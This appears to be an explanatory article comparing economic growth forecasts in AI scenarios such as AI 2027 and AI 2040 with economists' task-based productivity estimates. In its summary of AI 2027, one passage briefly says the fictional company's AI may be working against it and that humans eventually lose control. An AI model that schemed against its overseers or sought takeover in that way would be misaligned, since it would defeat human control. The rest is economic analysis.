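# Are the economic growth projections in AI scenarios too optimistic?

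## Growth rates, productivity and the size of the disagreement

A scenario forecast is a dated, concrete account of how artificial intelligence (AI) and its effects might unfold, written as a story, a run of a mathematical model, or both. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2025) is a well-known story of this kind. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) runs one model of the US economy to 2030 under three sets of assumptions. It comes from the Anthropic Institute, a research body of the AI company Anthropic. AI adds less than half a percentage point to yearly growth in the mildest scenario, while the economy grows 15 percent a year in the most extreme. Korinek, Jones and colleagues do not call any of the scenarios a prediction or assign them probabilities.

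Many AI scenarios need a growth figure, though not all include one. If a scenario has machines doing a large part of a country's paid work, its writer has to decide what happens to total output, because wages, tax revenue and the money for more data centres all come from it. The highest projected growth rates are far above anything a rich country has sustained, and most economists expect much slower growth.

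### What the terms measure

The US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) defines gross domestic product (GDP) in its quarterly release *Gross Domestic Product* (2000) as the output of goods and services that labour and property in a country produce. GDP growth is the yearly percentage change in that output after inflation. To combine millions of products into one number, statisticians average the growth in the quantity of each, weighted by its share of spending. In an example for consumer goods from the economist Philip Trammell, a 1 percent increase in the quantity of a good that takes 20 percent of spending adds 0.2 percent to the total. An industry can therefore expand quickly but add little to GDP growth if buyers spend little on its products.

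Labour productivity is output per hour worked. If ten bakers turn out 500 loaves an hour, their labour productivity is 50 loaves; if a bigger oven lets them turn out 600, it is 60. The gain came from the oven and not from a better way of baking. Economists use total factor productivity (TFP) for the part of output growth that extra labour and extra capital (machines, buildings, software) do not explain:

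TFP growth = output growth − (labour share × growth in hours) − (capital share × growth in capital)

The labour share is the part of national income that goes to workers. In the United States it is about 60 percent, and the owners of capital receive the other 40 percent. Suppose output grows 3 percent in a year while hours grow 1 percent and capital 3 percent. Weighted by these shares, labour contributes 0.6 percentage points of the growth and capital 1.2, which leaves TFP growth of 1.2 percent. Labour productivity rises by about 2 percent.

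The elasticity of substitution measures how easily more of one input or task makes up for less of another. A bus company that buys a second bus without hiring a second driver carries no more passengers, so the elasticity between buses and drivers is close to zero. More exactly, the elasticity is the percentage change in the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1 percent. If the price of machine work halves relative to human work and the elasticity is 2, firms use four times as much machine work for each hour of human work and spend twice as much on it. If the elasticity is 0.5, they use only about 40 percent more, and machine work's share of spending falls.

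This is why the literature pays so much attention to whether the elasticity of substitution is above one. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) puts the elasticity between capital and labour today at one or less, which means that scarce labour limits output however many machines firms buy. If AI raised it clearly above one, accumulating machines could drive growth by itself, and the growth rate and the labour share would both move outside the narrow ranges they have stayed in for generations. Korinek and colleagues assume an elasticity of 0.5 between tasks, and note that published estimates range from below one to above one.

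### Levels before rates

Because growth compounds, an economy that grows at an annual rate g doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + g) years. For low rates, this is about 70 divided by the growth rate in percent.

| Growth per year | Years to double | Income after 15 years | Income after 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 | 1.3 times today's | 1.8 times |
| 4.7% | 15 | 2 times | 4 times |
| 15% | 5 | 8 times | 66 times |
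| 30% | 2.6 | 51 times | about 2,600 times |

Even one percentage point of annual growth makes a large difference over decades. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of a survey of economists and AI experts, puts US output in 2050 at $43.7 trillion with 2.5 percent growth and $54.7 trillion with 3.5 percent.

In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026), the economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas advise forecasters to ask first how much richer the country will be in 15 years, and then work out the growth rate. They bet that most people arrive at lower numbers this way than by naming a rate directly. Becoming twice as rich in 15 years sounds like a lot, but it takes growth of only 4.7 percent a year. Growth of 16.6 percent a year would make the country ten times as rich in 15 years and a hundred times as rich in 30. If growth stays at 2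 percent for the first five years, doubling within 15 years requires about 6 percent a year for the remaining ten.

The exercise shows what a growth rate implies, but it is not evidence about AI. People judge which levels are plausible from lives spent in economies growing at about 2 percent, and someone convinced that machines will soon build more machines without human help may accept a tenfold rise. Moll and Imas grant that standard growth theory allows such a rise, but they think it very unlikely within 10 to 15 years because five separate assumptions about the economy would all have to hold. They regard growth of 4 to 5 percent as a more reasonable baseline.

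A level effect is a one-time rise in output that lifts growth only while it is happening. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, give the light bulb as an example. Productivity grew faster while the bulb was spreading. Once the market was saturated, output per hour stayed permanently higher but went back to growing at the old rate.

A 2023 projection by Martin Baily, Erik Brynjolfsson and Anton Korinek, summarised by the economist Tom Cunningham in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (2025), shows how far the two kinds of effect diverge. If AI makes cognitive workers 30 percent more productive, and their work makes up 60 percent of the economy, output rises by 18 percent. Spread over ten years, that adds about 1.7 points to annual growth, after which the extra growth stops. In a more optimistic version, AI also speeds up innovation, which permanently adds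 a further point to annual growth. With baseline productivity growth of 1.5 percent, output after 20 years is about a third higher than at the start without AI, almost 60 percent higher with the level effect alone, and nearly double with both. Extending a ten-year forecast to thirty years therefore requires deciding which kind of effect it describes.

### What economies have done before

US income per person has grown by about 2 percent a year for 150 years, Jones (2026) notes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*. Electrification, the combustion engine, antibiotics, computers and the internet all arrived in that time without visibly changing the long-run rate. Timothy Taylor, managing editor of the journal that published Jones's essay, suggests on his blog, *Conversable Economist* (2026), that the country may have needed all these inventions just to keep growing at 2 percent. On that reading,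 each invention raised the level of income without permanently raising its growth rate, and AI could do the same.

Growth varies more in single years. In 1999, at the height of the dot-com boom, total US output grew 4.8 percent, according to DBnomics' *Gross domestic product (line 1)*, a public copy of the BEA's figures. In February 2000, the BEA had estimated that year's growth at 4.1 percent. That 0.7-point revision is larger than several forecasts of what AI will add in a year, and seven times the 0.1 percent effect that Bank of America's economists could detect in May 2026, according to Fortune (2026). One year's GDP figures will therefore not confirm or refute the lowest forecasts.

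Output grew 6.2 percent in 2021, after falling 2.1 percent the year before. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), a wager made that August, excludes such rebounds. Moll and the investor Andrew Ho will pay the philosopher William MacAskill and two others if, at any point by the end of 2033, US output per person is at least 15 percent above its highest level from a year or more earlier. At odds of four to one, both sides would break even on average if the chance of such growth were 20 percent.

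The US economy has grown faster than 15 percent in a year before. In DBnomics' 2026 update, its highest growth rate since 1930 is 18.9 percent, in 1942, when war production employed workers and factories left idle by the Depression. No developed economy has sustained double-digit growth for long, and some economists in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey cited this as a reason to doubt that AI could produce such growth. The last ten-year period in which US growth averaged more than 3.5 percent ended in 2001.

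In *The Great Inflection?*, a debate in the magazine Asterisk, Tamay Besiroglu, who argues that explosive growth is possible, notes that poorer countries have grown at double-digit rates many times while catching up with richer ones. East Asian economies peaked at about 12 percent in the twentieth century. Such countries can buy existing machines, copy tested methods and move farm workers into factories that are known to be profitable, whereas a country at the frontier has to invent what it adopts next. Catch-up growth therefore shows that a society can build plants, train workers and reorganise itself fast enough to grow 10 percent a year, but not whether new ideas can arrive fast enough to support that rate. Explosive growth usually means about 30 percent a year, a pace that the Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, describes as unprecedented even for countries catching up.

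Besiroglu, like Trammell and Korinek, also appeals to a longer record. Growth was far slower before the Industrial Revolution than after it, so the steady rate of the past two centuries is the result of an acceleration. Both records are sound, but the 150 years of 2 percent growth are good evidence about technologies that leave human labour as the scarce input and much weaker evidence about a technology that could replace that labour.

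### The range of forecasts

Cunningham collected fourteen forecasts from March 2023 to September 2025. The lowest comes from Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate in economics, who expects AI to add 0.07 percentage points a year to US productivity growth. The highest, growth of 30 percent a year, comes from GATE, a model built by the research group Epoch AI. After a decade, Acemoglu's forecast would leave output 0.7 percent larger than it would otherwise have been, while growth of 30 percent a year would make it almost fourteen times its starting size.

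Twelve of the fourteen forecasts fall between 0.07 and 2.8 points. The other two, GATE's figure and one of 18 percent from Korinek and Donghyun Suh, come from models in which AI eventually does most or all of the work people now do. The twelve are not independent of one another. The Bank for International Settlements took its assumption of 1.5 points from Goldman Sachs and from Baily and his co-authors, while economists writing for the International Monetary Fund and the European Central Bank reused Acemoglu's method. Even forecasts that share a method can differ widely. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel applied the same formula as Acemoglu, as the MIT Stone Center shows in *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, but their median of 0.68 points is about ten times his result.

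The numbers also measure different things, as AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) acknowledges in a note. Acemoglu's figure is for TFP, Goldman Sachs's 1.5 points are for labour productivity, and GATE's 30 percent is for world output. The OECD equates a gain of 0.25 to 0.6 points in TFP with 0.4 to 0.9 points in labour productivity. The 18 and 30 percent figures are total growth rates, so AI's own contribution is two or three points smaller, and GATE's 30 percent is a rate the model reaches by 2035, not a ten-year average. Epoch AI's researchers wrote that they were surprised by how quickly growth accelerated in their own model. Ege Erdil, the model's lead author, does not himself predict that US growth will average 30 percent over the next ten years.

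People inside AI companies tend to give high figures for economic growth. Moll and Imas cite figures of 10 to 15 percent a year from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and 30 percent or more from the essayist Leopold Aschenbrenner. They also cite the Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas, who advises people to expect "economic doublings" in the 2030s. Moll and Imas take this to mean growth of 100 percent a year, though two doublings in a decade would need only 15 percent a year.

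### Three questions in one

Some of this disagreement comes from conflating separate questions. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) distinguish between how capable AI will become, how a given level of capability would affect output and jobs, and what policy should follow.

Moll and Imas believe an explosion in AI capabilities is already under way, but they think growth above 10 percent is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. Cunningham has argued that forecasters mostly agree on the economics and differ over how capable AI will become. To test this, Karger and colleagues asked people to forecast growth assuming that AI surpasses humans at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. Even then, the median economist expected growth of 3.5 percent in the late 2040s, and the median AI expert expected 5.3 percent. Only 5.2 percent of the variance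 in the forecasts reflected disagreement about capabilities, according to a summary quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026). So even if these respondents agreed on how capable AI will become, most of their disagreement about growth would remain.

The most likely growth rate is not enough to settle policy either, because the consequences of being wrong differ from case to case. A government that borrows against explosive growth risks a debt crisis if the growth never comes, as AI Frontiers points out, while one that plans for small changes may face mass displacement of workers with little support in place. Some dangers hardly depend on growth. Jones argues that weak links, the tasks machines cannot yet do, delay the economic gains from AI but may make the harms arrive sooner, since an attacker has to break only one link in a chain. An AI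 system that is better than every human at software engineering could help someone hack the financial system or a virology lab even in a year when GDP grows by only 2 percent.

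## What AI 2027 and similar scenarios say about growth

*AI 2027* gives no GDP growth rate for any year, although both of its alternative endings include an unprecedented economic boom. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and his team at the non-profit AI Futures Project published it in April 2025 as their best guess about the next few years. It follows OpenBrain, a fictional American AI company, almost month by month. In October 2027, a committee of company and government representatives learns that OpenBrain's best system may be working against the company, and the story splits. In the "race" ending, the committee keeps using the system and humans eventually lose control. In the "slowdown" ending, the company shuts it down and builds safer systems.

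### The economic claims in date order

Kokotajlo and his co-authors mention the economy mostly in single sentences. In the race ending, the claims come in this order:

| Date in the story | Economic claim |
|---|---|
| Late 2026 | Stocks have risen 30 percent over the year. AI takes some jobs and creates others. OpenBrain's annual revenue is $35 billion. |
| July 2027 | OpenBrain releases a cheap AI remote worker, and the hiring of new programmers nearly stops. |
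| August 2027 | The stock market is in a "historic boom". |
| December 2027 | GDP is "ballooning". |
| Mid-2028 | GDP growth is "stratospheric", and tax revenue grows equally quickly. |
| End of 2028 | Special economic zones, where governments waive the usual rules for new factories, turn out a million robots a month. |
| Late 2029 | Most people live on a generous basic income, and the Dow Jones index has passed one million. |
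| Early 2030 | Robots and factories have filled the zones and large parts of the ocean. |

AI 2027 makes modest economic claims about 2026. In the scenario, AI can do everything a computer science degree teaches, so junior software engineers struggle to find work, while people who can manage teams of AI agents earn a great deal. The scenario does not mention GDP until its account of December 2027.

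The zones would double in size in about a year if they had to supply themselves, but they double faster because they can trade with the ordinary economy. According to a footnote in *AI 2027*, this trade helps most at the start, when the zones depend on outside shipments and can take over existing equipment, and helps less as they outgrow the rest of the economy.

In a side note, Kokotajlo and his co-authors write that growth in their story accelerates by about 1.5 orders of magnitude within a few years, starting from an economy that doubles every 20 years. That is a factor of about 32, which cuts the doubling time to seven or eight months. The economy would then grow by roughly 200 percent a year, tripling annually, which is almost seven times the usual threshold for explosive growth.

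### From research to robots

The boom comes at the end of a chain of events that starts with AI research. OpenBrain uses its best systems mainly to build better ones. AI 2027 measures the effect with a progress multiplier. With a multiplier of 10, the company makes ten weeks' worth of ordinary progress in algorithms, the methods for training and running AI, in one week. The multiplier is 1.5 in early 2026, 3 in January 2027, 10 in June and about 50 in September. Total AI progress speeds up less, because about half of its normal progress comes from more computing power, which keeps growing at its usual pace. June's tenfold multiplier therefore speeds up total progress only about fivefold. By December OpenBrain has superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best human at every cognitive task.

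The public sees little of this before July 2027, when the company releases a cheaper system that still outperforms its typical employee. GDP is ballooning within five months, so the scenario assumes that firms adopt the system almost at once. Superintelligence does not reach the public until mid-2028.

In Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Scott Alexander, the blogger who co-wrote the scenario, distinguishes two kinds of obstacle. Shortages of computing power slow AI progress, while factory building times and regulation slow the automation of the economy. If both kinds are serious, AI and the economy have to advance together in a long cycle. In *AI 2027*, research advances inside the data centres of one company, OpenBrain, and AI passes human level before most of the economy has changed. OpenBrain needs customers and investors for this, but it does not need GDP to grow faster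 than usual. Most of the events of 2027 could therefore happen even if the boom of 2028 never came.

In AI 2027, the United States and China both set up special economic zones after superintelligence arrives, to speed their military build-up. Wall Street invests trillions of dollars. Displaced workers take highly paid construction jobs, where AI instructs them through phones and augmented-reality glasses. Some of the new industrial capacity makes weapons and consumer goods, but most goes into building more capacity.

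The slowdown ending gives more of the arithmetic behind robot production. US plants build about a million cars a month, so converting a tenth of the plants might yield 100,000 robots a month. OpenBrain, by then worth $10 trillion, can buy those plants with a fraction of a percent of its shares. In the scenario, the conversion goes about five times faster than the switch to war production in the 1940s, because superintelligent AI directs every step. OpenBrain expects robot production in this ending to reach a million a month by mid-2028, about six months earlier than in the race ending. The more cautious path oddly gets there first, which suggests that the dates did not come from a single calculation.

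Producing a million robots a month would not be enough to make growth stratospheric. If each robot sold for $30,000, roughly the price of a cheaper new car, twelve million a year would bring in $360 billion, just over 1 percent of US GDP. Most of the growth in 2028 would have to come from AI doing office work and research, from building the zones, and from what the robots produce.

### What the growth claims rest on

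The team published research supplements alongside the story. The timelines supplement forecasts when an AI company will have a superhuman coder, an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can, but much faster and more cheaply. One input is the length of the coding tasks that AI can complete. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, found that this length doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2024 and every four months after that. The takeoff supplement starts from the superhuman coder and forecasts how long each further step to superintelligence will take. Neither supplement forecasts economic output.

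On growth, the scenario has only a short side note of comparisons. The world economy doubles about every 20 years, and China's has doubled in less than ten. A car factory produces its own weight in cars in less than a year. Kokotajlo and his co-authors estimate that Tesla's Shanghai plant produces 1.5 million tons of cars a year and, judging by the weight of the Empire State Building, probably weighs less than a million tons itself. Plants and insects can double in weeks, and bacteria in hours.

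These comparisons show that no law of nature rules out a doubling time of a year. They are weak evidence that an economy could achieve it, since a car factory does not make its own steel, chips or presses, let alone another car factory. Kokotajlo and his co-authors admit that all this is hard to predict, and compare it to asking the inventors of the steam engine about modern car plants. They also refer readers to longer studies by Epoch AI and other organisations.

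All of the GDP claims also fall in the years the team was least sure about. It based its forecasts for 2025 and 2026 on existing trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores, and considered them much better grounded than the rest. It thought the advances of 2027 could plausibly come up to five times faster or slower. Korinek and colleagues class *AI 2027* as a "narrative account", separate from the formal models of fast growth. This label seems right for its economics, but less so for its forecasts of coding ability.

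### The record to December 2026

*AI 2027* makes no GDP claim for 2026 and does not describe GDP as "ballooning" until the following year, so national accounts cannot yet support or contradict it. The statement that AI has taken some jobs and created others is too vague to test because it would fit almost any labour market. A 30 percent rise in share prices would mainly reflect the profits investors expect, which may come years later or not at all.

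Company revenue is easier to check. A member of the team wrote on the blog Second Thoughts in 2026 that AI revenue was ahead of the scenario and company valuations were about on track. That spring, OpenAI was earning at an annualised rate of at least $25 billion and Anthropic at $19–20 billion, according to *Situational Awareness* (2026), a two-year scorecard of Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay of the same name. But AI revenue was below the roughly $100 billion a year that Aschenbrenner had sketched. The most generous estimate in March 2026 was about $60 billion.

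Accurate revenue forecasts don't help much in judging the growth claims, because the revenue is small relative to the economy. OpenBrain's $35 billion in revenue is about 0.1 percent of US GDP. If that revenue tripled in a year and all of the increase counted as new output, it would add about 0.2 percentage points to GDP growth.

In the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, another co-author, found that quantitative measures had progressed at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace. Averaging over individual predictions instead of categories gives a mean of 75 percent and a median of 84 percent, but they consider this a worse indicator. One low score was for "uplift", the amount by which AI speeds up research. According to the comment on Second Thoughts, the score was low mainly because the team had revised its estimate of how large uplift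 was to begin with. Everything that follows in the scenario, including the boom, depends on uplift, so this miss weakens the growth claims more than the revenue figures support them.

### How the dates have moved

When AI 2027 came out, Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion, the point at which AI research starts to accelerate itself, had already moved from 2027 to 2028, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. The scenario kept 2027 because he still considered it the single most likely year. Lifland, also on the team, had a median of 2030 for a superhuman coder.

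In July 2025 the team revised its timelines forecast and moved the median a year and a half later. A new version of its forecasting model, the AI Futures Model, was released on 31 December 2025 and puts fully automated coding in 2031, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Kurzweilomics Revisited*. According to the February 2026 grading exercise, the step from automated coding to superintelligence would fall between late 2027 and mid-2029 if progress stayed at 65 percent of the scenario's pace. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected it to come later, because they thought computing power and the number of human researchers would grow more slowly.

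In a late July interview on the 80,000 Hours Podcast, Kokotajlo gave a median of the end of 2028 for the full automation of AI research, according to a summary by Rodriguez and Cox (2026). That is a harder milestone than automated coding, so his personal timeline was much earlier than the December model's.

These revisions all concern AI capabilities. A delay in automating research postpones the boom by the same amount of time but does not make it smaller. In January 2026 the AI Futures Project invited readers to forecast the coming year's benchmark scores, revenues, uplift and public opinion, but not GDP.

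### AI 2040

The AI Futures Project's next scenario, *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, does include growth figures. Its six named authors, who include Kokotajlo, Lifland and Thomas Larsen, present it as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the United States and China agree to slow AI development and check each other's compliance, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Kokotajlo and his colleagues put the chance of such a deal at 5 to 20 percent.

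Rodriguez and Cox report that even with this slowdown, GDP is growing about 85 percent a year by 2032–33. In the mid-2030s governments hold AI at the level of top human experts. These AI workers are cheaper and faster than people, and their number doubles once or twice a year. Countries agree to cap their economic growth at one doubling a year, and they enforce the cap by limiting computing power and trading permits for it. By 2036–37 only 8 percent of Americans have jobs.

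According to a footnote quoted in a reader's comment below the announcement, "our economic model" projects that world GDP will grow about 200-fold during the 2030s, and that it would grow more without the limits on AI and robots. This growth averages 70 percent a year. At 2 percent a year, the same increase would take more than 260 years.

In the scenario, most Americans live on a "citizen's dividend", which the government pays out of fees for computing and robot permits. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario, says the dividend rises from $25,000 a person in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035. A news article on the broker Webull's site instead gives $45,000 in 2032, $1 million by 2035 and $10 million by 2040. In both accounts, the dividend at first grows much faster than the cap allows the economy to grow. Alexander explains that the scenario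 ties the dividend to computing power because the prices of most other goods collapse. The dividend is therefore a poor guide to growth in output.

*AI 2040* also has an economics supplement, so its growth rates have a stronger basis than the adjectives in *AI 2027*. But they still depend on a political deal that its authors think unlikely, and on AI that does not yet exist. Kokotajlo says that freezing AI at its mid-2026 level would bring a transformation on the scale of the internet over 20 years. The internet did not visibly change the 2 percent trend in US income, so almost all of the 85 percent has to come from future systems. Alexander writes that he is "wrong about everything" if AI brings only a few impressive innovations in the 2040s.

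### Essays and remarks

Other scenario writers don't commit to one path. *The future of AI*, by the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, describes five scenarios, ranging from a new AI winter, in which progress stalls, to an intelligence explosion. The think tank offers them so policymakers can test plans against different futures.

People who work or have worked at AI companies have also given growth figures without a scenario or a model. Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, expects explosive growth as part of a sequence much like the one in *AI 2027*, with an intelligence explosion between 2027 and 2029. The figures that Moll and Imas quote from Anthropic's Dario Amodei and Sholto Douglas come from remarks. Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, has speculated about triple-digit growth starting in the late 2020s or early 2030s, according to the Foundation for American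 Innovation.

| Source | Kind of claim | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* | Narrative | About 200 percent a year, converted from "1.5 orders of magnitude" |
| *AI 2040* | Model output within a policy proposal | About 70 percent a year on average in the 2030s |
| Korinek and colleagues, most extreme scenario | Model output | 15 percent a year by 2030 |
| Aschenbrenner | Essay | 30 percent a year or more |
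| Amodei | Remark | 10 to 15 percent a year |
| Douglas | Remark | "Economic doublings" in the 2030s |
| Musk | Remark | 100 percent a year or more |

Critics can trace a model's output back to its assumptions and change them one at a time. They can check whether each event in a narrative leads to the next and whether the dates come true. A remark is much harder to check because it may omit which country it covers, when the growth starts and how long it lasts. Company staff know more than outsiders about the next generation of AI systems, but this does not make them experts on how economies absorb new technology. Their employers also benefit when investors expect a boom.

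People who expect AI to transform the economy disagree with each other about growth almost as much as they disagree with the sceptics. At Amodei's upper figure of 15 percent a year, an economy would be four times as large after ten years, compared with 200 times as large in *AI 2040*.

Forecasts of this kind also predate current AI. Around 2005, the economist Arnold Kling discussed the prospect of human-level AI and predicted that growth would make the US debt burden look like "a molehill by 2040". In January 2026, the Foundation for American Innovation pointed out that more than half of that time had passed and asked readers whether any of the prediction felt true.

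## How the share of work done by AI turns into output

In *AI 2027*, GDP is "ballooning" within five months of the release of a cheap AI worker, but the story gives no calculation that links the two. Economists have a standard calculation for this step, based on a theorem that Charles Hulten published in 1978.

### Hulten's theorem and the task formula

According to Hulten's theorem, when a task becomes cheaper, the economy's productivity rises by the percentage fall in cost multiplied by the task's share of GDP. Suppose bookkeeping costs a country 2 percent of GDP and new software cuts that cost by 10 percent. This frees 0.2 percent of the country's resources, which it can use to produce about 0.2 percent more.

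For a small change, nothing else about the task matters. Total output is about the same whether or not clients order more bookkeeping, and whichever industries hire the bookkeepers who leave. In an efficient economy, the last dollar of resources produces about the same value everywhere, so moving a few resources between uses hardly changes total output.

The theorem is less accurate when savings are large, because large savings change the spending shares. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is below one, people spend a smaller share of their money on the tasks that AI has made cheap, so each further saving on those tasks is worth less and the simple calculation overstates the gain. The calculation can also be wrong where a few powerful firms keep prices far above costs, because resources are then more valuable in some uses than in others.

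An economy has thousands of tasks, so most studies replace the long sum with four averages:

TFP gain = labour share × share of tasks affected × share of those actually done with AI × cost saving per task

The formula includes the labour share because it weights tasks by the wages paid for them, and wages are only about 60 percent of national income. Multiplying the two middle terms gives the share of human work that AI takes part in. If AI can help with every task but firms use it for only half of them, the effect is the same as if AI can help with half and firms use it for all of those. However capable AI is, it has no effect on the economy if nobody uses it, as Anton Korinek told NPR in *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact the U.S. economy* (2026).

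Some economists measure the saving per task in natural logarithms, which suit large changes better than percentages. A log saving of 0.45 means that each unit of the task costs 36 percent less, so the same money buys 57 percent more of it. For small savings, all three numbers are nearly equal.

The answer is a total gain over some period, which makes it a level effect. Dividing it by the number of years gives AI's average contribution to annual growth.

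### One formula, two forecasts

Daron Acemoglu's *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2025) made this the usual method for AI forecasts. Acemoglu concluded that AI would raise US productivity by no more than 0.66 percent over ten years. Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, put different numbers into the same formula and got 6.8 percent. The MIT Stone Center sets their inputs side by side:

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio |
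|---|---|---|---|
| Labour share, adjusted for exposure to AI | 53.5% | 57% | 1.07 |
| Share of tasks affected | 20% | 60% | 3.0 |
| Share of those that are profitable to do with AI | 23% | 50% | 2.2 |
| Cost saving per task | 27% | 40% | 1.5 |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% | about 10 |
| TFP gain per year | 0.07 points | 0.68 points | about 10 |

The largest difference is in the share of tasks affected. Acemoglu used an estimate by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, who assessed whether a language model could greatly shorten each task. They found that such tasks account for 19.9 percent of GDP. Aghion and Bunel preferred a figure of about 60 percent from economists at the International Monetary Fund, who rated the abilities jobs require instead of the tasks. The IMF figure is a share of tasks, not GDP, but Aghion and Bunel assumed the two would be similar. A study for the International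 Labour Organization that rated tasks, as Eloundou and colleagues did, found 18.5 percent for advanced countries.

The evidence from 2023 therefore favoured the lower number, a ceiling of 20 percent for the whole decade. That ceiling now looks low, because by Korinek and colleagues' measure, people were already using AI for tasks that make up 14 percent of US work in late 2025.

Both forecasts base their estimates of the share of tasks worth doing with AI on a study of computer vision, software that interprets images. Maja Svanberg and colleagues found that at current costs, US firms would profit from using it on only 23 percent of the tasks it could do. Acemoglu applied that figure to the next ten years. Aghion and Bunel objected that this assumes the cost of AI won't fall for a decade. The share would rise to about 50 percent after ten years if computing costs kept falling by 22 percent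 a year, and to about 80 percent if they fell by 50 percent a year. Aghion and Bunel have the better argument on this point, although both forecasts use evidence about image recognition to predict the use of language models.

The estimates of savings per task come from a handful of trials. Acemoglu averaged a 40 percent gain for professional writing and analysis with a 14 percent gain for customer service staff. Aghion and Bunel kept the 40 percent figure but used 25 percent for customer service, because the gain had grown to that level after the first months. They also added a trial in which programmers gained 56 percent, so their average is 40 percent. They say Acemoglu left that trial out because it tested a narrow task.

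Replacing one input at a time with Acemoglu's value lowers Aghion and Bunel's forecast of 0.68 points a year. It falls to 0.23 with his share of tasks affected, 0.31 with his share of profitable tasks, and 0.46 with his saving per task. Aghion and Bunel's own range runs from 0.07 to 1.24 points, depending on which published estimates they use.

Acemoglu suspects that even 0.66 percent is too high. The early trials tested tasks that are easy for AI to learn, while many of the remaining tasks depend on context and have no objective measure of success. On this view, the average saving should fall as AI spreads to harder work.

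As a check, Aghion and Bunel looked at past technologies. Labour productivity growth rose by 1.3 percentage points in Europe as electricity spread in the 1920s, and by 0.8 percentage points in the United States during the digital boom that began in the mid-1990s. These figures are not directly comparable with 0.68, which is for TFP. In both cases growth later fell below its earlier rate. Aghion and Bunel expect the gain from automating the production of goods and services to be temporary too, though they think AI could permanently speed up research. They also warn that the few large companies that control data and computing power could keep out new competitors and hold growth back.

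The formula can also produce much larger numbers. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) estimates a gain of about 20 percent over a decade, based on experiments in which people used language models to help with consulting, data analysis and management tasks. The calculation is 0.199 × 1.751 × 0.57. It uses the same share of tasks as Acemoglu but a gain of 175 percent on each, extrapolated from the trend across successive models.

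That estimate has no term for the share of tasks that firms actually do with AI, so it in effect assumes that they use AI wherever it could help. It also treats the percentage gain in productivity as the percentage saving in cost. A worker who produces 2.75 times as much per hour is 175 percent more productive, but the cost of each unit falls by only 64 percent, a log saving of 1.01. With that log saving and Acemoglu's 23 percent for the missing term, the estimated gain falls from 20 percent to 2.6 percent. That is still four times Acemoglu's estimate, almost entirely because the saving per task is larger.

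### The Anthropic Institute's three scenarios

Korinek and colleagues put the same four terms into a model of the US economy that runs month by month to the start of 2030. They divide jobs into cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office work) and all others. In the model, AI affects only the tasks in cognitive occupations, which employ 62.4 percent of workers.

Each task consists of many instances. If the task is reviewing contracts, for example, each contract review is an instance, so AI can do some of the reviews while lawyers do the rest. AI automates an instance when it does all the work, and augments one when a person still does the work but gets more done per hour.

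The three scenarios differ in how far AI spreads and how much it saves:

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Inputs for 2030** | | | |
| Share of tasks affected | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of those done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Share of all work done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Saving per task (log) | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| Share of AI use that is automation | 50% | 75% | 90% |
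| **Results for 2030** | | | |
| TFP above the path without AI | 0.7% | 3.1% | 13.4% |
| GDP above the path without AI | 1.6% | 8.3% | 32.4% |
| GDP growth over the preceding year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |

Without AI, the model economy grows 2 percent a year. A chart in *How AI might reshape the economy* (Brown, 2026) shows US GDP reaching $33.6 trillion in January 2030 at that rate, compared with $34.1 trillion in the modest scenario, $36.3 trillion in the substantial one and $44.4 trillion in the extreme one.

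In the substantial scenario, the formula gives:

0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.032

Labour receives 60 percent of income. AI affects 30 percent of tasks, firms use it for 40 percent of the instances of those tasks, and the log saving on each instance is 0.45. Multiplying these four numbers gives a TFP gain of 0.032, or about 3 percent. The exact solution is slightly lower, at 0.029, because people spend a smaller share of their money on the tasks that AI has made cheaper. In the extreme scenario, the formula gives 0.144, while the exact equations give about 0.12 before any effect of AI on research. The gap is wider in that scenario because the savings are larger.

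Aghion and Bunel's forecast and Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario both have 30 percent of work done with AI (60 percent times 50 percent in the forecast, 50 percent times 60 percent in the scenario). The forecast adds 0.68 percentage points a year to productivity growth, while the scenario ends with the economy growing 15.4 percent a year. The scenario assumes twice the saving per task, measured in logs, and reaches 30 percent by 2030 instead of after ten years. It also counts the output of the extra machines and software that firms buy, which a forecast of total factor productivity leaves out. A forecaster can therefore accept the 30 percent share and still reject double-digit growth.

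### Which inputs come from data

Korinek and colleagues have data for their starting point, mid-2026, but assume all the values for 2030. They put the share of tasks affected in 2026 at 14 percent, with 10 percent of those done with AI, which implies that AI was used in about 1.4 percent of US work. With a log saving of 0.35, the formula gives a TFP gain so far of about 0.3 percent.

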